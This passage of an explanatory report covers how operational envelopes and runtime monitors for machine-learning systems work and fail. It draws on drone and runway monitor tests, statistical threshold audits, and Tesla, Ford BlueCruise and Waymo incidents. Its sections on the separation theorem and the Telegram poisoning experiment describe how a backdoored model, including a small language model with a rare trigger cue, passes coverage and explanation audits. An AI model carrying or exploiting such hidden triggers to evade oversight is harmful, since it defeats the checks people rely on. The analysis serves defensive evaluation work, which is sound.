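Suppose a deployment starts in normal conditions and the stress then increases in one direction. Coverage fails at some level t_C and fidelity at some level t_F, and the envelope ends at

t = min(t_C, t_F).

In the January row of the table, for example, S exceeds its limit when the training set shrinks from 2,400 messages to 1,200, while coverage is still 0.926. Fidelity therefore sets the boundary for smaller training sets.

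This formula describes the whole envelope only if a guarantee that fails at one level of stress also fails at every higher level, and the Telegram measurements contradict that assumption. Shakhovska and colleagues measure drift by how easily a classifier can tell a month's messages from January's, on a scale from 0 to 1. Drift peaked at 0.75 in March and fell to 0.57 by May, but coverage kept falling. With 1,200 training messages, coverage was acceptable in March but too low at May's smaller drift.

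The limit on S happens to exclude both points. If the limit had been 0.25 instead of 0.20, the envelope would have included the point with a drift of 0.75 and excluded the one with 0.57. A developer who found that the model worked at 0.75 would have been wrong to assume that it worked at every smaller drift. A better measure of drift might restore the single boundary, but someone would have to show that for each new application.

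Shakhovska and colleagues also prove that the envelope always contains some points. The proof assumes that both guarantees hold in normal conditions, which isn't always true. In their tests on eight standard collections of news, reviews and social media posts, S was still about 0.27 with 1,500 training texts. None of the eight models would have been inside the envelope at any training size they tried, by the limits used for Telegram.

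When training data were both scarce and mislabelled, the combined effect on the error was roughly the sum of the separate effects in all three data sets tested. The researchers had expected combined stresses to do more damage than that. The envelope still shrinks quickly under combined stress, because a point falls outside it as soon as either guarantee fails.

### The separation theorem

The argument for requiring the fidelity guarantee rests on a theorem about *prediction-side certificates*. These are quantities that depend only on the distribution of inputs, correct answers and model outputs during certification, such as accuracy, coverage and calibration error. For any β between 0 and 1 and any γ between 0 and ½, the *separation theorem* states that there are two models f and f′, a certification distribution P and a deployment distribution P′ such that:

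- every prediction-side certificate has the same value for f and f′;
- the explanation fidelity is 1 for f and at most 1 − β for f′;
- f′ is less accurate than f on P′ by at least γ.

The proof constructs such a pair from a *dormant input* v, which is 0 in every case that can occur during certification. It could record whether a message contains a certain word that no test message contains. If s(x) is the score that f computes without using v, then f′ has the score

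s′(x) = s(x) + W v,

where W is a weight. The three parts of the theorem follow in order:

1. During certification v is always 0, so s′(x) = s(x). The two models give identical outputs, and every prediction-side certificate agrees.
2. The sensitivity to v is 0 for f and W for f′. A large enough W separates their explanation profiles by at least β.
3. In deployment, v is 1 in some cases. Adding W to their scores flips predictions, and with enough such cases the accuracy of f′ falls by at least γ.

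With W = 8, for example, a score of −3 becomes 5. A logistic model converts these scores to probabilities of about 5% and 99%. Shakhovska and colleagues ran a simulation with this weight. Both models had coverage of 0.882 and accuracy of 82.4% during certification, but the fidelity of f′ was only 0.19. Once v became active, the accuracy of f′ fell to 40.9%, while f's stayed at 82.4%.

A test that uses only samples from certification therefore can't distinguish the two models better than chance. If it flags 5% of sound models, it also flags 5% of compromised ones.

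A second theorem covers an input that is not completely dormant but varies slightly during certification, with a standard deviation of at most ε. The difference between the models' certificates then shrinks to zero as ε does. In simulations, the coverage gap stayed below 0.005 for ε up to 0.1, while the fidelity gap stayed near 0.4. Measuring a coverage of 0.88 to within 0.005 takes about 16,000 labelled cases, so many test sets would be too small to detect the coverage gap.

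### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem proves that hidden failures of this kind can exist, but doesn't establish how common they are. Shakhovska and colleagues present the pair of models as an existence proof and don't claim that deployed models typically contain a dormant input.

A tester who suspects a particular input can also look for such a failure without reading the model's weights, by setting v to 1 and watching the output. The theorem doesn't cover this test because it restricts the tester to samples from P. The test becomes impractical when the trigger could be any of an enormous number of phrases.

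An envelope check can also block the failure. Because v is always 0 in the certification data, a range check based on those data would reject every case with v = 1. Even in the near-dormant case with ε = 0.1, a value of 1 is ten standard deviations from the mean if v averages 0. The dangerous cases get through only if the check ignores v or isn't strict enough about it.

The fidelity guarantee can also miss a compromised model. In one Telegram experiment, an attacker adds a rare cue to some of the frequently forwarded messages in the training data, then attaches the same cue to other messages after deployment. As the share of altered training messages in that class rises to 80%, the attack's success rate rises from 28% to 88%. Coverage stays near 0.90, and accuracy on validation data altered in the same way improves from 73% to 89%. The explanation reveals a change, with S rising from 0.10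 to 0.18, but S stays below the limit of 0.20, so the compromised model would remain inside the competence envelope.

The same attack on a small language model succeeded in 99% of cases once the attacker had altered a fifth of the training messages in one class. Coverage on clean data barely changed. The explanation audit also missed the trigger, because Shakhovska and colleagues computed the explanations on texts that never contained it, so it had almost no weight in the profile. An auditor can read the weight of v directly in a linear model, but auditing a language model this way requires texts that activate the fault, which again means guessing the trigger.

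### What abstaining achieves

Shakhovska and colleagues also let a model decline to answer when its estimated risk of error is high. They estimate the risk without using correct answers, and report that declining cuts the error by 28%. This figure matches a test on Reddit posts about climate. When the model answered only the half of the posts with the lowest estimated risk, its error rate was 23.4%, compared with 32.4% on all the posts. On Telegram, the same rule cut the error rate from 29.2% to 18.9%.

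If the model's error rate averaged 32.4% over all the Reddit posts, it must have been about 41% on the unanswered half. Abstaining therefore helps only if the fallback gets fewer than 41% of those posts wrong, which isn't demanding for a question with two equally common answers.

### Stating what "inside" means

A careful statement names the variables that the envelope limits, the data behind it, the date, the model version and the bound. For an invented runway detector, it might read as follows:

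> With 95% confidence, version 3.2 of the installed network makes errors, on average, on fewer than 2% of approaches within the listed limits for distance, angle, visibility and image noise. This applies to landings like the 4,000 daytime ones recorded from January to June 2026, none of which were used to set the limits.

The list of variables shows that nobody has set a limit for dirt on the lens. The data show that the 2% doesn't apply to night landings, and because it is an average, some kinds of daytime landing may be worse. The date matters because the conditions and the right answers can change later.

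The version matters because a change that leaves the outputs mostly intact can still alter what a model relies on. When Shakhovska and colleagues deleted the smallest 70% of the weights in a Telegram model, coverage stayed at 0.88 but S rose to 0.26. If the operator of the runway detector installs version 3.3, the listed limits still describe the same landings, but someone has to measure the error rate again.

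## How reliable is the check on a running system?

On a running system, an envelope check relies on sensors, maps and thresholds, so it can fail even if the envelope is right. The German Aerospace Center tested such a check in flight on a drone that looks for people on a landing site.

### A flight test with a drone

*Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) reports drone flights made at Cochstedt airport in October 2022 to prepare for air taxis, which must not land while someone is standing on the landing pad. The team used a six-rotor drone with a downward-facing camera and a small neural network that draws a box around each person it finds. Mannequins took the place of people.

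The network's operational design domain (ODD) was narrower than the conditions in which the drone itself could fly:

| Condition | Drone | Network's ODD |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 0 to 100 m | 20 to 50 m |
| Speed | 0 to 15 m/s | 0 to 10 m/s |
| Camera angle | −45° to 45° | −10° to 10° |
| Place | The airfield | Four overlapping zones of the airfield |

Torens and colleagues chose these limits from the available training data and engineering judgement. A person covers fewer pixels when seen from higher up. Speed can blur the image, and a tilted camera shows people from an unfamiliar angle. The zones keep trees, cars and houses out of the background.

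Even a simple altitude limit depends on more than one source of data. Satellite positioning gives the drone's height above a mathematical model of the Earth's surface, but the ODD limits its height above the ground. The software converts one to the other by subtracting the ground's elevation, taken from a stored map. If the map were 5 metres too low at some spot, a drone at 17 metres would appear to be at 22, and the check would wrongly admit it.

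Other monitors examine the image itself. They compute four properties, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Brightness and saturation are averages over all pixels. The *edges* value is the share of pixels where the image changes sharply. *Entropy* measures how varied the grey levels are:

H = −(1/8) Σ p(i) log₂ p(i),

where p(i) is the share of pixels with grey level i. Dividing by 8 makes the largest possible value 1, because there are 256 levels. An image with low contrast uses few grey levels and so has low entropy. The monitors compare these values with fixed limits and with the values found in the training images.

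A switch marks the network's detections as trusted only if every monitor accepts the image. Otherwise a warning light comes on and a counter shows how many images the monitors have rejected in the last 30 seconds. The pilot still sees the picture and decides what to do, since the monitors aren't yet connected to the autopilot.

The drone flew the same route twelve times. On six flights, the team deliberately broke at least one ODD limit, for example by flying at 80 metres or tilting the camera by 45 degrees. Before the last flight, the team put three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a blurred camera.

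### What the flight test found

The flights produced 6,993 images. Torens and colleagues picked 587 at random and labelled them by hand, marking 684 objects for the network to find. Precision is the share of the network's detections that are correct, and recall is the share of the marked objects that the network finds.

| Images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| All flights | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Inside the ODD | 0.96 | 0.87 |

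They don't give separate scores for images outside the ODD, but these figures set limits on them. If w is the share of the objects that appeared in images inside the ODD, then

0.51 = 0.87 w + r (1 − w),

where r is the recall outside. Since r can't be negative, w is at most 59%. If half the objects were inside, the recall outside was only 15%, and if a third were inside, it was 33%. The network was clearly much worse outside its ODD. The size of the improvement from 0.51 to 0.87, however, depends on how many flights the team chose to make outside the limits, like the pooled scores discussed earlier.

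Inside the ODD, the network still missed 13% of the objects. For an air taxi, a missed person is the dangerous error. The network processes up to 15 images a second, so a hovering aircraft would get many chances to find someone. But consecutive images look almost identical, so if the network misses a person in one, it may well miss the same person in the next.

The results don't show how often the monitors would leave the pilot without usable detections. The share of images rejected in these flights would be a poor guide, because half the flights were deliberately flown outside the limits. Torens and colleagues discuss a trade-off between accuracy and availability. A stricter cut-off for the image monitors should improve the accuracy of the remaining detections, but it leaves fewer of them.

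The system also needs a rule for what to do after a rejection. If it switches the network off for the rest of the flight, a single climb to 51 metres could end the network's use. Switching the network back on as soon as the drone returns below 50 metres could make it turn on and off repeatedly when the drone hovers near that height. One remedy would be to switch the network off above 50 metres and back on only below 48.

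The flight with the taped lens shows why the image monitors are necessary. It met every limit in the table, flying at 40 metres and 5 metres per second with the camera pointing straight down. Brightness, saturation and entropy were also similar to those on the other flights. Only the edges value differed, never exceeding 0.01 with the tape on and never falling below 0.1 without it, so any threshold between those values would have separated the two groups perfectly. This is encouraging, but the result comes from one severe fault at one airfield, and a thinner layer of dirt could be harder to detect.

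### Three kinds of monitor on the same images

The runway study, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, compares monitors on the same 2,212 clean test images. Two of them are the filters described earlier, the ODD monitor, which checks the aircraft's position and attitude, and the out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor, which checks four image properties. The study adds a *model monitor*, which runs after the network and rejects an image if the numbers in the network's last layer fall outside the ranges seen when the network was right in training.

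The study counts the errors each monitor catches (the safety gain), the errors it misses (the residual hazard) and the correct answers it rejects (the availability cost). The first three columns of the table are percentages of all images. The last column, calculated from the other three, is the error rate on the images the monitor doesn't reject.

| Monitors | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct answers rejected | Error rate on accepted images |
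|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6% |
| OOD | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9% |
| Model | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1% |
| ODD and model | 7.4 | 12.7 | 20.3 | 17.6% |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7% |

Using all three monitors roughly halves the number of missed errors, but together they reject 41% of the images. Rejecting 41% at random would have cut the missed errors from 20.2% to 12.0%, so most of the improvement comes from answering less often. The study concludes that availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

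The ODD monitor made far less difference here than the ODD limits did in the drone test. The network was wrong on 22% of the images this monitor rejected, hardly more than on the rest. This is possibly because the drone flights went far outside the limits, at 80 metres instead of 50 and at 45 degrees instead of 10. A network may still perform well on images that are only slightly outside the limits.

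The monitor also covers only part of the written ODD. The ODD excludes fog, but the images come without weather data, so the monitor checks only the aircraft's position and attitude. When the researchers added artificial fog, noise or blur to the images, the position data stayed the same and the ODD monitor couldn't detect the change. They therefore tested the other two monitors on 15 kinds of damaged image. In these four examples, all figures are percentages of the images:

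| Damage | Errors with no monitor | Errors missed by OOD monitor | Correct answers rejected by OOD monitor | Errors missed by model monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight noise | 31.9 | 0 | 67.9 | 28.0 |
| Heavy noise | 81.6 | 0 | 18.4 | 76.9 |
| Medium fog | 26.1 | 6.2 | 58.7 | 20.4 |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6 | 32.7 | 13.4 | 32.6 |

The OOD monitor rejects nearly every noisy image. This is sensible when the noise is heavy and the network is usually wrong, but with slight noise the monitor discards two correct answers for every error. The OOD monitor also misses most of the errors that frosted blur causes. The model monitor misses most of the errors in all four rows, perhaps because it relies on numbers from a network that the damage also disrupts.

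The OOD monitor also rejected 19% of the clean images. The study gives 1% as an example of how much of the training distribution to cut off for each property. Even with 1% cut from both ends of all four ranges, the monitor should reject at most 8% of images that resemble the training data. The test images show 79 runways that weren't in the training set, so they may look different from the training images.

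### Checking a whole dataset

Before buying a classifier, a hospital may want to know whether it will work on the hospital's patients in general. The hospital has plenty of scans but no verified diagnoses for them. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for this situation. The test compares the user's unlabelled data with the developer's labelled test data to check whether accuracy has fallen by more than a chosen margin m. The result is either "suitable" or "inconclusive".

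The filter works in four steps:

1. For each input, compute twelve signals from the classifier's output, such as its highest confidence and how evenly it spreads its confidence over the possible answers.
2. On a separate set of labelled data, fit a simple formula (a logistic regression) that turns these signals into a probability that the classifier is right.
3. Average this probability over the test data and over the user's data, which gives an estimated accuracy for each.
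4. Run a *non-inferiority test*. This starts from the assumption that the user's accuracy is worse than the test accuracy by more than m, and answers "suitable" only if the data contradict that assumption strongly enough.

Suppose the estimated accuracy is 85% on the test data and 82% on the hospital's scans, and the margin is 5 points. The lowest acceptable value is 80%, so the hospital is 2 points above it. With 1,000 cases in each set and a standard deviation of 0.25 in the estimated probabilities, the standard error of the difference is

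√(0.25²/1,000 + 0.25²/1,000) ≈ 0.011,

or 1.1 points. The hospital is about 1.8 standard errors above the limit. If its true value were right at the limit, a result this good would occur about 4% of the time, so at the usual 5% level the answer is "suitable". With only 500 cases in each set, that chance rises to 10% and the answer is "inconclusive". An inconclusive result can therefore mean either that the classifier is unsuitable or that the hospital supplied too few scans.

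The weak point is step 2, because the formula may be wrong on the user's data. Suppose the classifier is overconfident on the hospital's scans and its true accuracy there is 78%, not 82%. The real drop is 7 points, so the filter has approved an unsuitable model. Pouget and colleagues recommend labelling a small sample of the user's data to measure this error, then correcting the margin:

m′ = m + Δ_test − Δ_user,

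where each Δ is the estimated accuracy minus the true accuracy. Here the corrected margin is 5 + 0 − 4 = 1 point. The hospital would then need an estimated accuracy of at least 84%, and it would fail. Without some knowledge of these errors, Pouget and colleagues prove no limit on the rate of wrong approvals. If the hospital has to label scans anyway, it could measure the accuracy directly. The filter is more useful afterwards, on later batches of scans, as long as the estimation error stays about the same.

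In the largest experiment, which used a classifier that sorts satellite images by land use, Pouget and colleagues ran nearly 29,000 comparisons with a margin of zero and no correction. The filter never returned "suitable" in the roughly 8,400 comparisons where accuracy had fallen by more than 3 points, but it wrongly approved a few cases where the drop was smaller. When accuracy was more than 3 points higher on the user's data, the filter approved at least 80% of the time. The comparisons reuse 46 sets of user data and three trained models in different combinations, so they provide much less evidence than 29,000 independent comparisons would.

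The filter detects only changes in the inputs, so it misses concept shift. It also assesses only average accuracy, so a hospital can get the result "suitable" even when the classifier fails on a small group of its patients. Pouget and colleagues say that the method doesn't address safety-critical uses in which every case matters. The filter can't replace an envelope check on individual inputs, but it can detect a general decline in accuracy among the cases that the check admits.

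### Setting a threshold and auditing it

To count a check's false admissions and false exclusions, an evaluator needs contexts whose true status is known from another source. For the drone, a laser rangefinder could supply the true height.

Changing a threshold usually reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. Suppose the drone's height estimate can be wrong by up to 2 metres. If the check admits estimates from 20 to 50 metres, it will sometimes admit a drone that is really at 18.5 metres. If it admits only estimates from 22 to 48 metres, it avoids these false admissions but rejects some flights inside the ODD, about 13% of them if the drone spends equal time at every height from 20 to 50 metres.

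The data used to choose a threshold can't also show how well it works. In the conformal method described earlier, the threshold was the fifth-smallest affinity among 99 records from inside the envelope. If there are no ties, four of those records fall below it, so the false-exclusion rate on them is about 4% whatever the records contain.

*Conformal Tradeoffs* (Zwart, 2026) proposes a procedure called *Calibrate-and-Audit*. The developer chooses a threshold using one dataset, freezes it, and measures how it behaves on a second dataset that was not used to choose it. Because the rule is fixed, each audit case is like a toss of the same biased coin, and standard formulas give an exact confidence interval. For example, if the check admits 6 of 300 outside contexts, the false-admission rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7% to 4.3%. The interval applies to future use only if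 future cases come from the same source as the audit cases, and Zwart names drift as the most serious practical limitation.

Zwart also corrects for the variation between calibration sets described earlier. With 99 records and a 5% budget, the true false-exclusion rate exceeds 5% for about 44% of possible sets. To keep that share to at most 10%, a developer has to use the second-smallest affinity as the threshold instead of the fifth-smallest. The check then excludes fewer inside contexts but will probably admit more outside ones. In Zwart's simulations with 100 calibration cases, the ordinary method missed its coverage target 41% of the time and the corrected method 9.6%.

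The audit should also record what the system does with each type of case. One of Zwart's examples is a classifier that predicts whether chemicals are toxic in a particular test. It can answer "toxic" or "not toxic", or leave both possibilities open. These are the audit results as percentages of all chemicals:

| True class | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Both left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not toxic | 58.1 | 7.0 | 20.1 |
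| Toxic | 10.6 | 1.1 | 3.1 |

The classifier gives an answer for 77% of the chemicals and is wrong on about 11% of those. It is wrong 2% of the time when it answers "not toxic" but 40% of the time when it answers "toxic". Two rules with the same overall coverage can have very different error rates, so a user should ask for the whole table.

### Does the alarm separate good outcomes from bad?

A check can detect exactly what its designers intended and still be useless as a gate if what it detects has little to do with whether the output is good. *Hard-Gate Candidacy in a Deployed Validator Suite* (Xu, 2026) tests this for 13 automatic checks on an AI agent that builds small interactive programs on request. A program counts as broken if an AI judge failed it or a user reported that it didn't work. It counts as acceptable if it passed the judge, was published and drew no complaints.

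The test compares how often a check raises an alarm in each group:

J = (share of broken programs with an alarm) − (share of acceptable programs with an alarm).

A perfect gate has J = 1, and a check that raises alarms at random has J near 0. These are five of the results:

| Check | Alarms on broken programs | Alarms on acceptable programs | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script errors | 63 of 235 | 15 of 315 | 0.220 |
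| Engine metadata | 57 of 175 | 28 of 175 | 0.166 |
| Interaction test | 50 of 235 | 73 of 315 | −0.019 |
| Editable schema | 174 of 175 | 175 of 175 | −0.006 |
| Blank screen | 0 of 235 | 0 of 315 | 0 |

Testing 13 useless checks at the 5% level gives about an even chance that at least one will look useful by luck. After Xu corrects for this, only the first two checks in the table clearly separate the groups. Of the other 11, nine have effects that can't be distinguished from zero and two are borderline. The labels depend partly on the AI judge, and all the programs come from one system over a short period, so other sets of checks may do better.

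Even the best check would raise many false alarms if broken programs were rare. If 10% of programs were broken, the script-error check would raise a correct alarm on 2.7% of all programs and a false one on 4.3%, so about 60% of its alarms would be false.

The blank-screen check has a fault that a new threshold can't repair, so the developers would have to measure something else. The check samples scattered points on the screen and raises an alarm only if they all have nearly the same colour. It caught none of the 90 programs Xu obtained that people had labelled as blank. Blank programs are somewhat darker on average, but a brightness threshold that catches 84% of them also rejects 66% of the acceptable ones.

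By the same calculation, J is about 0.03 for the runway ODD monitor, which rejected 23% of the images that the network got wrong and 20% of those it got right. J is about 0.02 for the OOD monitor and about 0.12 for the model monitor. The test included only about 450 images that the network got wrong, so the ODD and OOD values could easily be due to chance.

This doesn't necessarily mean that the ODD monitor should be removed. The monitor is meant to detect when the aircraft has left the conditions for which there is evidence, and it may do that very well. A low J suggests that the network also works reasonably well just outside those conditions. The developers could then collect evidence there and widen the envelope, so that the monitor rejects fewer correct answers. Until then, the safety argument doesn't cover images from outside the current envelope, even if most of the network's answers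 on them are right.

### Piloting before freezing a threshold

Fixing a pass mark in advance keeps people from lowering it after a disappointing result, but the mark may turn out to be one that nothing could pass. Zhu and Zhang (2026) report how this happened to them in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*. They wanted to use a language model as a measuring instrument that reads part of a worked solution and judges whether the final answer will be right. They first required it to pass two reliability tests with thresholds fixed in advance.

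In the first test, the model twice scored four candidate solutions to each problem. The two rankings had to have a median correlation of at least 0.90, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, but the median was 0.400. The second test repeated 100 requests unchanged the next day. At least 99 had to return exactly the same ranking of ten candidates, but only 78 did. Nothing went wrong with the software in either test, and every request received a valid reply.

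The first threshold was out of reach because the four solutions were either all right or all wrong for about 84% of the problems, which left almost nothing to rank. The smallest gap between two scores was typically 0.0000000003, while a score typically moved by 0.007 when the model repeated its judgement. In a simulation that averaged up to 500 readings per judgement, which would have taken 748,000 requests, none of 500 attempts reached 0.90.

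The second threshold failed because the online service doesn't always give the same answer to the same request. Repeats on the same day agreed about 80% of the time, so the day's wait wasn't the cause. Zhu and Zhang found similar instability at all four providers they tested, with typical agreement between 74% and 88%.

A short calculation would have exposed the problem. If each repeat agrees with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least 99 agreements in 100 is

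p¹⁰⁰ + 100 p⁹⁹ (1 − p).

With p = 0.80, the chance of passing is about 5 in a billion. An instrument with a true agreement of 99% passes only 74% of the time. To pass 90% of the time, it needs about 99.5%.

Zhu and Zhang now recommend running a pilot before fixing a threshold. The pilot measures how much the instrument varies and the size of the differences it has to detect. A simulation then shows how often a healthy instrument and a degraded one would pass. They suggest fixing the threshold only if the healthy one passes at least 90% of the time and the degraded one at most 10%. If a healthy instrument agrees with itself 80% of the time and a degraded one 60%, a threshold of 70 agreements in 100 easily meets this standard. They estimate that a pilot of about 1,000 requests would have revealed both problems, compared with the nearly 53,000 requests they made.

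However, a threshold that an instrument can reach may be too low for the task. If the application needs 99% agreement and the pilot shows 80%, the instrument has to change. Zhu and Zhang's simulations suggest that making nine requests instead of one and combining their rankings would raise agreement to 99.9%.

The same problem can arise with envelope checks. Suppose a regulator required the runway monitors to catch 90% of the network's errors while rejecting at most 5% of its correct answers. All three monitors together caught 48% of the errors and rejected 39% of the correct answers, so no combination of them would come close to meeting the requirement. A pilot would show this before anyone spent money on a formal audit with fresh data.

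### When the check can't run

When a check gives no result, the system must still admit or reject the case. Xu found that several checks had to load a program and try it out, but skipped any program that seemed unsafe to test this way. In four sets of tests, they skipped 144 of 895 broken programs and only 1 of 972 acceptable ones. The system recorded each skipped check as a pass.

These checks therefore did not run on about 16% of the broken programs. If s is the share skipped, then

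share of broken programs caught = (1 − s) × share caught when the check runs.

Even a perfect check could catch only 84% of the broken programs in this system. Treating a skipped check as a failure would raise that limit, but it would also reject one acceptable program in about a thousand.

Zhu and Zhang had to discard two test runs for a similar reason. In each, a safeguard let through input that it didn't recognise. They now require a safeguard to refuse any input it can't read. For the drone, this would mean distrusting the network's detections whenever the satellite signal is lost, since the height is then unknown.

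Each refusal reduces availability, so engineers need to know how often refusals happen and why. Xu recommends recording whether each check raised an alarm, ran without raising one, or didn't run. The record should also include the reason for a rejection. In Xu's system, about a third of the AI judge's rejections listed no fault, which left the engineers with nothing to investigate. For an envelope check, engineers could use this kind of log to tell whether a falling admission rate came from bad weather or a broken sensor.

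## How are envelopes violated in practice?

A system violates its envelope when it keeps operating in a context outside it. Sometimes a person switches the system on in the wrong place, or the weather changes during a trip. The envelope may also lack a condition that matters, or the sensor that checks a condition may fail. Developers can also cause violations by changing the software or opening a new site without enough new testing. An accident often has several of these causes.

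A model can also fail inside its envelope, and an envelope check can't prevent that.

### Fallbacks

A system that leaves its envelope needs a fallback. For cars, the fallback depends on the SAE level of automation. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road constantly and take over without being prompted. At level 3, the car drives itself and prompts a person to take over when it is about to leave its operational design domain (ODD). At level 4, the car has to reach a safe state without relying on a person, usually by stopping out of the way. A model that only gives advice, such as a diagnostic classifier, can abstain and leave the decision to a doctor.

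Each fallback has limits. Handing over control takes time, and a car at 75 mph covers about 170 metres in five seconds. Stopping helps only if the car stops somewhere safe. When the power failed across much of San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis halted in traffic and caused gridlock, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026). California has since written rules for such situations, which require operators to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds and clear their cars from an emergency zone within two minutes of an order to leave, according to KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*.

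### Drivers on the wrong roads

In 2016, a Tesla using Autopilot, a level 2 system, hit a lorry crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, and the Tesla's driver died. Tesla intended Autopilot's steering function for limited-access roads, which have no crossings, but drivers could switch it on elsewhere.

The car did check whether the driver was paying attention, by measuring force on the steering wheel. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the trip and detected the driver's hands for a total of 25 seconds, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). The NTSB investigates accidents and recommends changes but can't impose them. After Williston, it asked six carmakers to build in safeguards that keep such systems from running in conditions they weren't designed for, which would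 make the envelope check automatic instead of leaving it to a sentence in the owner's manual.

Ford wasn't one of the six, because it didn't yet make level 2 cars, but its BlueCruise system has a check of this kind. The hands-free mode works only on limited-access highways that Ford has approved, and the car checks its location with satellite positioning and a detailed map. The NTSB praises this restriction. Even so, two BlueCruise cars were on approved highways in 2024 when they crashed and killed three people.

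### Permitted conditions that the system couldn't handle

These are the main limits on the hands-free mode of the 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E, the model in both crashes:

| Condition | Limit | How the car checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Road | Approved limited-access highway | Satellite positioning and map |
| Speed | At most 80 mph | The car's own speed |
| Lane | Visible markings on both sides, car centred | Forward camera |
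| Driver | Eyes on the road | Camera on the steering column |

On the night of 24 February 2024, a Mach-E in San Antonio, Texas, hit a stationary car at 74.7 mph and killed that car's driver. Eight days later, a Mach-E in Philadelphia hit a stationary car at 72.4 mph and pushed it into another, killing the drivers of both stationary cars. In both crashes, neither the Mach-E nor its driver braked or steered away.

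Part of the explanation is that BlueCruise, the hands-free mode, works up to 80 mph, but above 65 mph its adaptive cruise control ignores any vehicle that the car's sensors haven't detected moving. At those speeds, it won't slow down for a car that was already stopped when the sensors picked it up. Ford chose this deliberately, because signs and bridges can look like stopped vehicles from far away, and braking for them could cause other accidents. The owner's manual didn't mention the 65 mph limit.

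A separate emergency braking system works at these speeds, but only when the radar and camera together detect a hazard with high confidence. Ford told the NTSB that it wouldn't expect current systems to reach that confidence for a stationary target at high speed in the dark. The driver was therefore the only dependable safeguard.

Adding "no stationary vehicle ahead" to the envelope wouldn't solve this, because the car can't reliably check that condition in time. A 65 mph cap on the hands-free mode would be easy to check, and at that speed the cruise control can at least respond to stopped vehicles that it detects. But drivers then couldn't use the mode at the 70 mph speed limit on the San Antonio road. The NTSB recommends federal guidelines that would base the maximum speed on what the whole system can do.

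The Philadelphia crash also happened in a work zone, where the speed limit had dropped from 55 to 45 mph. A work zone alone doesn't switch BlueCruise off, and the lanes were still wide and straight enough for it. The car had a function that adapts the cruising speed to the speed limit, but BlueCruise didn't require drivers to use it. Drivers could also set the function to allow up to 20 mph over the limit, so even with it on, the car could have approached the stopped vehicles at 65 mph.

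The NTSB names the drivers' inattention, combined with alcohol in Philadelphia, as the probable cause of both crashes. It lists as contributing causes the San Antonio car's inability to detect the stopped vehicle and the poor integration of speed control in Philadelphia. *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024* (Skores, 2026) reports Ford's reply that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". The two statements are compatible because the equipment seems to have worked as designed, but the design allowed it to operate where it depended entirely on the driver.

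For new cars, the NTSB recommends that BlueCruise run only with emergency braking on, and that Ford allow less speeding. The rate of such crashes is hard to estimate. Ford has reported 32 crashes since 2021 in which its driver assistance may have been on, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More*. Dnistran's *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* reports that drivers have covered a billion miles hands-free. Dividing the crashes by the miles would be misleading because crash reports are probably incomplete. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an internet forum.

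### Checks that miss what they are meant to detect

The driver's attention was also a condition of BlueCruise's envelope, and the check on it failed in both crashes. If a driver looks away from the road for five seconds, the car gives a warning. The warnings grow more urgent, and if the driver still doesn't look up, the car brakes to about 6 mph or stops. But a 0.2-second glance at the road resets the five-second timer, so a driver could look away for 4.8 seconds out of every five, or 96% of the time, without a warning.

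In the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver looked at the central screen for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds and at the road for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The system classified him as attentive throughout. In the last half-minute, he had received two warnings and looked away for a total of 14 to 20 seconds.

Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme, asks for a stricter rule. The system has to detect when a driver's glances away add up to 10 seconds within a 30-second period, and the count resets only when the driver looks at the road for at least two seconds. The San Antonio driver's glances away exceeded this total, although a long enough look at the road could have reset the count.

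In Philadelphia, the camera recorded the driver looking ahead for the last five seconds. A photograph from inside the car shows her holding a rectangular object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators had another driver sit in the same position and look at a phone held there, and each time the system classed his gaze as on the windscreen. A stricter timer would not have helped, because the camera couldn't detect the phone. The NTSB wants new cars to detect both repeated short glances and phones held in the driver's line of sight.

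Fog creates a similar problem if a car uses the same cameras to drive and to judge whether it can see well enough. Since 2024, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has been investigating crashes in which Tesla's driver assistance didn't tell drivers to take over in fog or other poor visibility. In 2026, NHTSA moved the case to a stage that could lead to a recall of 3.2 million cars (Condon, 2026, *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*). The result may show whether the cars failed to notice the poor visibility or noticed it and gave no warning.

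A check can also miss a condition that still holds. One Waymo car was following a police officer's hand signals at a junction when something briefly blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company finished updating its software for such junctions on 6 November 2026. A check that uses only the current image might wrongly indicate that the officer has gone. It would be safer to assume that the officer is still directing traffic until the car has evidence that the officer has stopped.

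### A flood during the trip

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo taxi in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, but slowed down and drove in instead of stopping. The water carried it into a creek, and crews recovered it four days later, according to WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026). Nobody was hurt.

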